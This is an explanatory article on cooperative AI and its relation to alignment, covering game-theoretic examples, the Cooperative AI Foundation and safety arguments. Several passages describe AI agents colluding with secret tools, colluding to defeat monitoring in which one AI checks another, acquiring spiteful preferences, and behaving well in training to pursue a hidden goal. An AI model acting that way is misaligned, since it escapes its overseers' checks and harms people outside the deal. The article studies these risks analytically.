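# Cooperative AI as an approach to AI safety: arguments, dual-use concerns and critiques

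## What cooperative AI is and how its founders set it apart from alignment

Cooperative AI is a field of artificial intelligence research that aims to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It covers software agents that negotiate or share a road with other agents, tools that help humans reach agreements, and the rules under which large populations of agents or humans interact. Researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), proposed the field under that name in 2020. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity founded soon afterwards, funds research in it.

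The field closest to cooperative AI is AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system try to do what the people it serves intend. An AI agent's *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, such as the passenger in a self-driving car or the firm whose purchasing software negotiates with suppliers. Alignment research is mainly about the relation between an agent and its principal, whereas cooperative AI research is mainly about what happens when agents with different principals meet.

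### Mixed motives and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, sorts situations by how far the parties' interests agree. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *2 Mixed Motive Settings*, a unit of its introductory course, a situation is fully cooperative if whatever is good for one agent is equally good for the rest. In a fully competitive or "zero-sum" situation, such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. A *mixed-motive situation* falls between these, with interests that partly agree and partly conflict. The foundation puts virtually all human dealings in this middle category, including those in families and workplaces.

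Some mixed-motive situations are *social dilemmas*, in which each party gains by acting selfishly, though all would be better off if none did. The best-known model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's decision. In the table, A's payoff comes first and B's second.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
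| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Neither player has made a mistake, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that smarter players will avoid this outcome.

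### The 2020 paper and its complaint about zero-sum games

Allan Dafoe and seven co-authors wrote the founding text, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Dafoe was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. His co-authors (Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel) were at DeepMind, and Larson was also at the University of Waterloo.

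The founders of cooperative AI complained that machine learning research had focused too much on games in which players cannot cooperate. The field's famous multi-agent successes came in backgammon, chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft. Researchers have a good technical reason to prefer two-player zero-sum games, because the strategy that does best against the strongest possible opponent is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently. But an agent that trains only on such games has no opportunity to learn to cooperate.

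Games of pure conflict are also rare among possible games. If two players have two options each, and games are distinguished only by how each player ranks the four outcomes, there are 144 distinct games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Adding a third player usually gives some pair a reason to team up, if only against the third. These counts are weak evidence about the games people actually face, though Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is uncommon there too.

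To test the complaint, they sorted multi-agent papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", then looked at which kinds of paper each field cited. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by reward), around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They call the keyword sorting a rough proxy. By this measure, machine learning leans more towards conflict than other fields do, but the large majority of its multi-agent citations still went to other work.

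They also argued that timing matters. Cooperation relies on conventions and precedents, and bad ones could become locked in if AI systems arrive without cooperative skills, because they are hard to change later.

### Four cooperative capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues use the term *cooperative capabilities* for the skills and tools that make cooperation possible. They divide these into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrate each with self-driving cars and with small games that show what goes wrong when that capability is missing.

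Understanding means taking proper account of the consequences of one's actions and of how others will behave, including what they believe and want. A self-driving car needs it to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed the car. Without understanding, even parties who want the same outcome can fail to reach it. For example, a researcher who would be happy to work with a colleague on either of two problems may pick the wrong one because the researcher doesn't know which the colleague prefers.

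Communication lets agents share what they know directly, as when a car warns the vehicles behind it of debris on the road. Communication alone can be enough for agents to cooperate when their interests mostly agree. In the game Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who tries it alone does badly. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, both have reason to hunt the stag. When interests conflict, a speaker may gain by misleading others, and listeners learn to ignore what speakers say.

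Commitment is the ability to make a promise others can rely on. For example, one car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and a second car will open a gap only if the first commits to keep moving and not settle in the second car's lane. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A commits to cooperating if and only if B does. Only two of the four outcomes are then possible: both cooperate and get 3 each, or both defect and get 1 each. B therefore cooperates.

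Institutions are the norms, rules and formal bodies that shape behaviour across a population. In driving, an example is congestion pricing, with AI helping to work out the best charge. A charge can change the game's payoffs. If every defection in the table lost the defector 3 points, the 5 would become 2 and the 1 would become −2, and cooperating would score higher whatever the other player did. Repeating the game can also support cooperation. A player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 points that round (5 in place of 3), but loses 2 points in every later round if the other player then defects forever. Cooperation can therefore last if each player values the next round at least half as much as the current one.

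The authors acknowledge that some of these capabilities can also serve exclusion and coercion.

### The boundary with alignment

Dafoe and colleagues call alignment a "vertical" problem and the core of cooperative AI "horizontal". In alignment, a machine agent is subordinate to one clear principal, the human, who has "normative priority", meaning that when their preferences differ, only the human's count. The core problems of cooperative AI involve several principals, whose preferences all deserve weight.

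The division rests on whether researchers take agents' fundamental preferences as given. Alignment researchers try to shape the machine's preferences, while cooperative AI researchers study what agents can achieve together with the preferences they already have. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an alignment researcher would check that the payoffs A's software pursues match those of A's principal. A cooperative AI researcher would start from the table as it stands and look for a way to move from 1, 1 to 3, 3.

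A perfectly aligned human and machine hardly pose a cooperation problem, because they want the same thing. Dafoe and colleagues call such pure common interest "an edge case in the space of cooperation problems". If alignment falls short, researchers turn to methods of control, which make the human's preferences prevail anyway. In their 2020 paper, Dafoe and colleagues place these methods mostly outside the field too. The field focuses instead on bargaining, credible communication, trust and commitment, which they think alignment research gives relatively little priority.

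Cooperative AI and alignment differ mainly in emphasis, and their research overlaps. An agent that bargains well has to learn what others want, and learning what humans want is a central technique of alignment. The 2020 paper covers that research under "understanding". Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher giving a personal view in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2021), expected that an AI system better at cooperating with humans in particular would also be easier to align with its own principal.

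*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) later tries to put the distinction into mathematics, but uses the word "alignment" on both sides of it. The paper separates problems of control, between a principal and its agent, from problems of cooperation between agents. Either kind can come from a lack of capability or from a clash of preferences, and the paper calls both kinds of clash alignment problems. In its example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or by 2 on the beach road. The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and get 3. Splitting up would give 6 and 2, a higher total, but the car on the beach road would be worse off. Both cars could be serving their passengers faithfully.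 The clash is between the passengers, so it is horizontal in the 2020 sense, even though the paper calls it an alignment problem.

### The Cooperative AI Foundation

Four of the eight authors (Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel) made the case to a wider audience in *Nature* in May 2021, with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz. The University of Waterloo, Larson's employer, summarised their commentary as a call for more research on cooperative games, on norms, and on social tools that promote cooperation. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the foundation's original web page, the initial commitment of $15 million came from the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit that worked on the quality of life of future generations.

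That funder has since changed its name twice, to Polaris Ventures in 2022 and later to Macroscopic Ventures. Its current aims include reducing existential risks from conflict, partly through cooperative AI, according to *Macroscopic Ventures*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. It was also an early investor in the AI company Anthropic.

The Cooperative AI Foundation describes its mission as supporting research that raises the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI, for everyone's benefit. It makes research grants, funds doctoral students and runs workshops and seminars. It says it prefers to support work on skills that are hard to use for harm. One of its tests for a grant is whether the work would happen anyway. The boundary with alignment therefore matters to its funding decisions, because funding work that alignment teams were about to do would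 add little.

The foundation has close links with Google DeepMind. Two of its six listed trustees work there. Dafoe is its Senior Director of Frontier Strategy and Governance, according to GovAI, the Oxford centre's successor. Graepel led a team there on "post-AGI futures" when he joined the foundation's board in October 2025 (Norman and Hammond, 2025, *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that matches humans in all areas. Three of the foundation's seven advisers, Leibo, Hughes and Natasha Jaques, also have Google DeepMind posts. Dafoe, Graepel, Leibo, Hughes and Larson, another adviser, are five of the 2020 paper's eight authors.

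The other trustees are Hadfield, Horvitz of Microsoft, Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, and Jesse Clifton, who works for Macroscopic Ventures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was listed as a prospective trustee in 2021 but is not on the current list. In September 2026 the foundation named Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute as its first chief executive. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) gives October as the starting date and identifies Hadfield as chair of the board.

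### A field without a settled definition

Dafoe and colleagues warned that without a technically precise scope, "Cooperative AI" could acquire "an amorphous cloud of meaning" and absorb neighbouring ideas such as aligned AI, trustworthy AI and beneficial AI. They thought joint welfare was a precise enough target. But they also described the field as a bet about where productive conversations lie, and they included work as distant as language translation.

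Cecilia Elena Tilli, now the foundation's associate director for research and grants, was confused about the field's scope when she joined. Her EA Forum post *Cooperative AI* (Tilli, 2024) lists six descriptions of the field that she had collected while preparing for her job interview. She found them contradictory and could not tell from them what cooperative AI was *not*. All six appear word for word in the 2020 paper. Three come from a single sentence listing the field's goals, so "contradictory" is a little strong. But the descriptions range from building agents with particular skills to any AI research that helps solve cooperation problems, which is a wide range for a paper that called for precision.

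Tilli concluded that others shared her confusion, since people in the field had no agreed definition and were still discussing its limits. She prefers to define alignment as the problem of making one powerful system act on good human values, and cooperative AI as the problem of making things go well when there are many systems, many human groups and values that sometimes conflict.

She also had difficulty with the term "cooperative intelligence", which appears in the foundation's mission. The definition she finds most useful is an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and with many kinds of other agents. She admits that this can sound to a newcomer like another name for alignment.

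Tilli answers with the example of a social dilemma. Suppose two groups each have an AI system that is fully aligned with them, and the two systems meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Each system makes the rational choice for its own side, and both sides end up with a payoff of 1 when they could have had 3. Tilli understands cooperative intelligence as whatever capability would have got them to the better outcome. In a later reply to a comment on the post, she said she would now put more weight on mixed-motive settings, where the parties are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed.

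This separates the two problems, but it is less clear whether it justifies the phrase. In a single round with fixed payoffs, an agent that understands everything about the game still defects. To reach 3, 3, the players need a way to commit, different rules, or to care about more than their own payoffs. Caring in this way is a *cooperative disposition*, a tendency to cooperate as distinct from the ability to do so, and giving an AI system the right dispositions looks a lot like alignment work. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *4 Cooperative Agents*, another unit of its course, calls a formal definition of a cooperative agent "tricky" and a subject of ongoing research. It adds that most people would probably choose an assistant that negotiates good deals for them over one that always puts the common good first.

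Leibo, one of the founders, has since moved to a different definition. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, defines cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones, not as a capability one can add to a system. Competition between individuals can be part of that process. This definition fits less well with a programme of skills for individual agents, where it fits poorly, than with what the 2020 paper called institutions, which Dafoe and colleagues already described partly in terms of selecting equilibria.

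The meaning of "alignment" also varies. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes one usage in which aligning a system means only making it carry out tasks more reliably. Whether cooperative AI is alignment under another name therefore depends on which meaning is used. If alignment means getting a system to try to do what its own principal intends, the vertical and horizontal problems are different, though some research serves both.

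## Would aligned AI systems need separate research on cooperation?

Cooperation between AI systems could be a different problem from alignment and still not need its own research programme. Aligned systems might work out how to cooperate without help, or existing laws and markets might push them into it. The safety argument for cooperative AI denies this, and it has four premises:

1. Many powerful AI systems will exist, and they will act for different principals.
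2. Systems aligned with their principals will inherit the conflicts between those principals.
3. Even very capable systems will sometimes fail to escape conflicts that are costly for everyone involved.
4. Research done now can make such failures rarer or less harmful.

As in Tilli's example, two perfectly aligned systems can still both defect in the prisoner's dilemma and get a payoff of only 1 each. If they work for competing firms, further alignment work would not help, because neither system has misunderstood or disobeyed its firm.

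Agents can end up with a bad outcome for everyone even when their interests conflict only slightly. *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, a set of lecture slides by the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, describes two agents that each supply part of a service. Each picks a quality from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, and the worse part determines the quality of the whole. Both agents care mostly about overall quality, but each also gains slightly from supplying the worse part. If both pick 100, they score 111 each. One can then raise its score to 112 by dropping to 90, which cuts the other's score to 90. The other does best to drop to 80, and so on, until both supply 0 and score 11 each.

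Games like these show that alignment does not guarantee cooperation, but not how often aligned systems will face such situations or whether they could change the rules first.

Many powerful systems will probably exist. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call a future shaped by a single superintelligence "unipolar", and in that future the system would have no equals to bargain with. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by contrast, treats the spread of AI agents, and of shared standards that let them communicate, as a sign that an economy of agents is inevitable. "Inevitable" seems too strong, since one developer could still pull far ahead, but the premise only requires a period in which several powerful systems coexist.

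People disagree about how others should behave, so AI systems aligned with different people will have different aims and will almost certainly inherit those people's conflicts. The forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* predicts that such systems would act too fast for any human process to settle their disputes, which would probably spiral out of control. That prediction assumes that the systems cannot settle disputes themselves, because the people on the other side would not accept the result. This assumption is doubtful, since people often accept deals that lawyers negotiate for them.

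### Why capable systems might still fight

The dispute is mostly about whether capable systems would fail to avoid costly conflict, and whether research could help. Jesse Clifton, Sammy Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni examined both questions in a series of posts that ends with *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which focuses on preventing s-risks (futures with suffering on a vast scale). Clifton is now a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation.

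The three authors identify two conditions for technical work on conflict to achieve something that work on alignment and general capabilities would not. AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict, and alignment must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing that conflict.

Some researchers trace conflict between rational agents to private information, commitment problems, miscoordination and conflict-seeking preferences. A simple bargaining problem can illustrate each cause. Suppose systems A and B dispute a resource worth 100. If they fight, each loses 10 and the winner takes the whole resource. If each is equally likely to win, each expects 40 from fighting, so both would do better with an equal split.

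Private information can prevent a deal. Suppose A knows that it would win nine times out of ten, while B still believes the odds are even. A expects 80 from a fight and won't accept less. B expects 40 and won't concede more than 60, so no split satisfies both. If A could prove its strength, B would expect nothing from a fight, and they could agree on a split that gave A, say, 90. Telling B isn't enough, because a weak A would make the same claim.

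A commitment problem can arise even if both sides know they are equally likely to win. Suppose A is growing stronger and will be able to take B's half next year. If A cannot bind itself to honour an equal split, B does better to fight now for an expected 40.

Miscoordination can come from too much commitment. A and B might each vow in advance to accept nothing below 60, hoping that the other will give way. Both vows may be perfectly credible, and the two systems then fight. (In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) the word has a narrower meaning and applies only to agents that share a goal.)

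Conflict-seeking preferences, such as spite, make fighting attractive in itself, and training could create them by accident. If developers train several systems side by side and keep only the one with the highest score, a system gains by lowering its rivals' scores as well as raising its own. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni think this could leave the system with a lasting preference for harming others.

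Parties that could prove their strength and make binding promises would avoid conflicts caused by private information and commitment problems. These abilities would not prevent conflicts caused by spite, or conflicts between parties that had already committed to incompatible demands.

Dafoe has coined a name for an opposing view, the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis", according to which sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. If this is right, progress in general capabilities will solve the problem and separate research will add little. (Coining the name does not mean that Dafoe believes the hypothesis.)

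Software has options that humans lack. Conitzer describes a program for the prisoner's dilemma that reads the other player's code, cooperates if the code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both firms use this program, each gets 3. A firm that switches to a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. This arrangement is fragile because a one-character difference between the programs would break it. Caspar Oesterheld, one of Conitzer's collaborators, designed a sturdier program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program and does what that program would do against it. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

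Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni see two obstacles to relying on such methods. Computing limits may prevent a system from proving what it knows or from making a promise that others can check. Adopting these methods may also be risky in an early period when several AI systems are gaining power. A system that opened its code to a rival, for example, might expose its weaknesses. These obstacles make the super-cooperative hypothesis uncertain without refuting it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni expect the real disagreements to be about quantities, such as how likely and how large the conflicts would be. They also assume, without argument, that the losses would be big enough to matter.

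### How aligned systems could lock in bad bargains

An aligned system would presumably ask its principal before starting a destructive conflict. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni therefore look for conflicts that none of the principals would endorse after proper reflection. Aligned systems would end up in such a conflict only if they either lacked some cooperative capability or misunderstood what their principals want in a conflict, and consultation also failed to catch the problem.

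Relying on aligned AI systems to solve cooperation problems without separate research could fail in several ways. Developers might settle on a design that cannot make credible promises or reveal private information, and discover this too late to change it. A system might unintentionally distort its principal's preferences, so that the principal approves a decision they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe might leave people unable to correct a system that is acting on a misunderstanding.

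A system can also misjudge the other side, even with unlimited data. The *Alignment Newsletter* summarises an example by Clifton that uses the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Suppose the responder has always rejected offers below $4 in repeated play. It may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it may have committed to refusing unfair offers. Both explanations fit the record equally well, however long it is. In a final one-off game, a system that believes the responder was building a reputation will offer $1, since the responder has no future offers to protect. If the responder had in fact made a commitment, it will reject the $1 and both will get nothing.

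Developers may also be able to reduce conflict if alignment fails. If they avoid training systems in direct rivalry, even a misaligned system might be less spiteful. They would have to do this early, before the system starts behaving well in training only to serve a goal it already has. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni admit that steering a misaligned system in any particular direction seems difficult, and they are more hopeful about coarse changes like this one. Such changes could help avoid outcomes worse than extinction, which matters most to people who prioritize preventing s-risks.

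The most serious objection to doing the research now is that aligned AI assistants could do it later, and much faster. The three authors largely accept this. They recommend leaving questions that can wait to those assistants and concentrating on mistakes that people or machines might make before then, such as rash early commitments. They also have in mind a manual that tells the overseers of aligned systems how to avoid failures of cooperation. They conclude that alignment research might still be the better way to reduce conflict, but that some AI safety effort should go to work on conflict itself.

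### Christiano and Critch on priorities

In a 2020 blog post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Andrew Critch argued that progress on aligning one AI system with one person would not be enough to prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He wanted computer scientists to prepare for demands that society would later make of AI, such as fairness and accountability, because governments find it easier to require something that researchers have shown to be possible. A dispute in the comments under the post was more about institutions than game theory.

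Critch accepted most of the case for working on cooperation but doubted one of the field's main methods. In scores he called "entirely subjective", he gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together by reward, only 2 out of 10 for its help with existential safety. He expected its main use to be helping companies deploy fleets of fast-interacting machines that might endanger society. He saw more promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate in competitive settings, but warned that this could also help machines collude against humans. He gave 7 to computational social choice, which studies how to combine many people's preferences, and 8 to accountability in machine learning. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, also got 8, although alignment researchers do much of it.

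Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI on human feedback, replied that solving alignment for single systems would open two "default" routes to coordination. First, people could keep forming firms and governments as they do now, and use the same techniques to align AI with an organisation. Second, AI systems representing individuals could deal with one another through existing institutions, such as markets and democracies. Christiano agreed that important problems would remain, but asked which of them technical research could address. He preferred to improve institutions directly and to make AI better at tasks that help guide society, and did not think computer scientists were the best people for either job.

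Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on every person's agency would not automatically make society healthier, and might bring on a destructive outcome sooner. He argued that an AI system also has to fit into society by being transparent and visibly fair and beneficial, because otherwise disputes over what it is doing, and for whom, will add to political instability and competitive pressure. He thought developers should build in these features from the start rather than hope that an aligned system would work out that its users need them. He also thought an existential catastrophe was most likely to come from problems other than individual misalignment.

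Christiano and Critch disagree mainly about whether institutions would still work once AI systems take most of the actions. Christiano's routes rely on courts, markets and elections, which now depend on people being able to follow events. Critch expected events to move too fast for people to follow. Neither had much evidence, and there is no close historical precedent. Critch's reply is also only partly an argument for cooperative AI, because transparency and visible fairness are properties of a single system that an alignment team could work on. Critch later said that he wanted people to work on both problems, not to abandon alignment.

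### Shah's assessment and the turn to language models

Rohin Shah, giving a personal view in the *Alignment Newsletter*, saw three ways the agenda of the 2021 *Nature* commentary could reduce existential risk. First, AI systems that are generally good at cooperating should be less likely to fall into traps such as failed bargaining or races to make commitments first. Second, systems that are good at cooperating with humans should be easier to align and should deal better with people other than their principals. Third, AI that helps humans and others cooperate could help with pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Shah felt best about the third because it seemed to leave the most room for improvement.

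Shah was less sure about the method the commentary promoted for cooperation between AI systems, which was multi-agent reinforcement learning. He found it plausible but not obvious, and suggested that it might work better to train a large language model on text and then fine-tune it to be cooperative, with humans judging its behaviour.

Developers have since moved closer to Shah's alternative. They build many of today's agents on large language models, which they adjust with feedback from humans or from AI systems that apply written principles. This strengthens the doubt about starting from groups of agents that learn by reward, because language models already contain a good deal of human knowledge about promises, bargaining and fairness.

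Fine-tuning may not be enough. A person who rates one agent's answers sees only one side of an interaction, but the bad outcome in the prisoner's dilemma results from both players' choices. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect that current alignment methods will need changes for agents that deal mainly with other agents. Researchers may still need to train and test language models in groups, even if Shah was right about where to begin.

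### Google DeepMind's position in 2025 and 2026

Google DeepMind employs several of the field's founders, but its main published safety strategy leaves out most of the problem. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which Dafoe co-authored, divides the risks of severe harm into four areas. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the AI system to cause harm. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, while in mistakes it causes harm without knowing it. Structural risks are harms from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's alignment would have prevented. Two aligned systems stuck at the 1, 1 outcome would fit this description if the stakes were high enough.

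The strategy covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues call structural risks a much bigger category, but exclude them because each risk often needs its own solution and a developer cannot easily supply the new norms or institutions required. They don't say that these risks are unlikely. They add that alignment techniques would help indirectly, since governments could set looser, more human standards for AI if developers knew how to train systems to meet them. Like Christiano, they leave much of the work to institutions outside the laboratory.

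Eight months later, Tomašev and four colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for a wider agenda. They think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork", a network of agents that can together do what none of them can do alone. In their example, an agent coordinating a financial report sends one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures and a third to analyse them with code, then combines the results. They expect such networks to have a cost advantage, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks.

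Part of the evidence Tomašev and colleagues gave is already out of date. They noted that most models could not yet handle software tasks of three hours or more, but the strongest models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day. If single systems become fully general first, the patchwork of agents will matter less as a route to AGI, though Tomašev and colleagues argue that making groups of agents safe would still take work.

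Their proposed defence has four layers: the design of the market in which agents trade, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Alignment of individual agents belongs to the minimum standards, so they treat it as necessary but not sufficient. The market rules are meant to change agents' incentives. For example, filling a shared database with repetitive material makes searches worse for everyone, so an agent would pay a high fee to add text that is 95% redundant. An agent that takes on a high-stakes task would put down a deposit and lose it for malicious or negligent conduct. These fees and deposits apply the same idea as the charge on defection in the prisoner's dilemma to a whole economy.

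The paper suggests that such a market might be easier to govern than a single AGI, because regulators could observe dealings between agents more easily than reasoning inside one system. It also identifies serious weaknesses. Safety checks could make careful agents slower and more expensive than careless ones. Agents could overwhelm the humans who are supposed to approve important actions, and whoever captured the central infrastructure could turn off the safeguards. The paper does not test its design and acknowledges that many parts still need development. It calls for more alignment research on agent markets, which is in effect a call for work on cooperation under the name of alignment.

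Other supporters make the same general point. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that individually aligned agents can take part in harmful collective behaviour, such as cascades that spread through a whole population. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that the vast majority of AI safety research has looked at single systems.

In June 2026 Google DeepMind put $10 million into research on what happens when millions of agents interact without supervision, according to TIC's en la Web's *Google DeepMind tiene miedo de sus propios agentes* (2026), a Spanish blog post about an *MIT Technology Review* article. Shah, who leads the company's research on AGI alignment and safety, said that agents following other agents' instructions could produce fraud and cyberattacks that nobody could predict by studying one model in a laboratory. The same month, Montti's *Google DeepMind Admits Large-Scale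 AI Agent Deployment Is Unsafe Today* (2026) reported that a senior scientist at the company said any system at scale will naturally fail. This remark is about large systems in general, so it supports the headline only loosely.

The Spanish blogger agreed with Shah about the danger but was sceptical of Google's response. Only weeks earlier, the company had used its developer conference to promote agents that negotiate with one another, and $10 million is small compared with what it spends on AI. But it is a large sum for research on cooperation, equal to two thirds of the money that launched the Cooperative AI Foundation.

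## How skills for cooperation can also serve threats and collusion

More funding for research on cooperation is good only if people and machines use the resulting skills mostly for good. Dafoe and colleagues listed three downsides in their 2020 paper. Cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group. Skills that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce. And cooperation often depends on punishment and rivalry, so it may be hard to teach agents to cooperate without also teaching them to punish and compete.

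### Cooperation that harms outsiders

The prisoner's dilemma table counts only the two players' payoffs. Suppose a third person, C, loses 6 if A and B both cooperate and nothing otherwise. If A and B both defect, they get 1 each and C gets 0, for a total of 2. If a new skill lets A and B cooperate, they get 3 each and C loses 6, so the total falls to 0. The skill helps A and B as much as it would without C, but it does harm overall. Cooperation lowers the total whenever C loses more than 4, the amount A and B gain between them.

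Two firms competing on price are in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers benefit as long as the firms don't cooperate to fix prices. Dafoe and colleagues also mention students who share answers in an exam, journal reviewers who take payments from authors, and criminals who use reputation systems on the dark web. Researchers call such unwanted cooperation *collusion*. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) points out that language-model agents can collude using the same communication and coordination that let them share work.

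Collusion could also undermine alignment. Some safety methods use one AI system to check another, and these methods may fail if the two systems collude. A commenter on Tilli's forum post *Cooperative AI* worried that making AI systems more cooperative could break an alignment scheme that would otherwise work. Tilli agreed and said the Cooperative AI Foundation was already asking for proposals on detecting and preventing collusion.

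### How the same skills serve coercion

In the 2020 paper, coercion means getting something from someone through threats or force. Most of the skills it requires are also needed for cooperation.

An agent that understands what the other side wants can find a deal that suits both, but it can also find out what the other side fears and use that to make threats. *Back-fire Risks*, a unit of the Cooperative AI Foundation's course, warns that "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others think and feel, can serve manipulation and deception. To cooperate with someone who has reason to doubt it, an agent must also learn which messages others find honest, and it can use the same knowledge to lie convincingly.

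Sanctioning means punishing those who break a rule. People who share a fishery can protect the stock by shutting out anyone who overfishes, but a powerful agent can use the same ability to punish others for refusing its demands. Removing the ability also creates a risk, because others can exploit an agent that always cooperates. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an evolutionary model in which individuals became less cooperative once the automated agents around them seemed cooperative enough.

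Sanctions also make coercion part of cooperation. A legal contract, for example, works because each party accepts punishment if it breaks the terms. Dafoe and colleagues add that rivalry between groups has been a major driver of cooperative skill. They suggest that strong competition between groups may be a good way to train AI agents to cooperate, but such training would probably also make them better at competing and coercing.

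The ability to make credible commitments is the clearest case of a cooperative skill that can also serve threats. Suppose A and B must divide 10, and both get nothing if their demands add up to more than that. Suppose also that without commitments they would settle on 5 each. If only A can credibly commit to demanding 8, B does best to accept 2, so A gains 3 at B's expense. If both commit to demanding 8, both get nothing.

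*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the example of two drivers heading towards each other to show how a commitment can force someone else to give way. One driver rips out the steering wheel and throws it from the car, so the other has to swerve. The report warns of an "arms race" in commitments between AI assistants whose users want different things, such as different restaurants or suppliers.

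A's promise in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate if and only if B does raises B's payoff from 1 to 3, whereas the demand for 8 cuts B's share from 5 to 2. Both rely on A's ability to bind itself and prove it. Conditional commitments can be harmful too, since a threat such as "pay me or I will hurt you" is conditional.

Commitments can also protect whoever makes them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of committing not to negotiate with terrorists, which removes their reason to make threats. But a party that is known to be able to make binding commitments may become a target for coercion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States might reassure other countries about its use of powerful AI, warns that this ability could help adversaries coerce the country into particular commitments.

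### Would more cooperative skill do good overall?

Dafoe and colleagues propose, as a baseline, a "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large, widely shared increases in cooperative skill tend to improve welfare broadly, even after subtracting the harms. They give three arguments for it.

Cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a side effect. If many actors become better at cooperating, the total benefits should often exceed the harm.

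The example with C shows how much the argument depends on the word "widespread". If C can bargain too, C could offer A and B 2.5 each to keep defecting. They would then have 3.5 each, which beats the 3 they get by cooperating, and C would lose 5 instead of 6. The total would return to 2. The argument still holds in a sense, but C is 5 worse off than before A and B learned to cooperate, and the payment closely resembles protection money. C also needs to know what A and B are doing, have something to offer and be able to trust them. The customers of a cartel rarely meet these conditions. If AI systems learn to make deals with one another much faster than people do, people in general could end up in C's position.

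Dafoe and colleagues hope that gains in coercive skill mostly cancel out, just as two chess players who both take lessons gain little advantage over each other, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They think this is most true of coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive threats, they appeal to deterrence, arguing that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive because leaders who have them hold back.

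The division of 10 is a problem for this argument, even though neither side wants to destroy anything. Suppose each side can commit to demanding 8 but must decide whether to do so before seeing the other's choice.

| | B commits | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A commits | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| A waits | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

In one equilibrium, each side commits with a probability of 60%. Committing then brings an average of 8 × 0.4 = 3.2, and waiting brings 2 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.4 = 3.2, so neither can do better by changing. Both would have got 5 if neither had been able to commit. The ability to commit leaves both worse off here because 36% of the time both commit and the whole 10 is lost. In other equilibria, one side always commits and the other always gives way, so nothing is lost, but the side that commits keeps the advantage.

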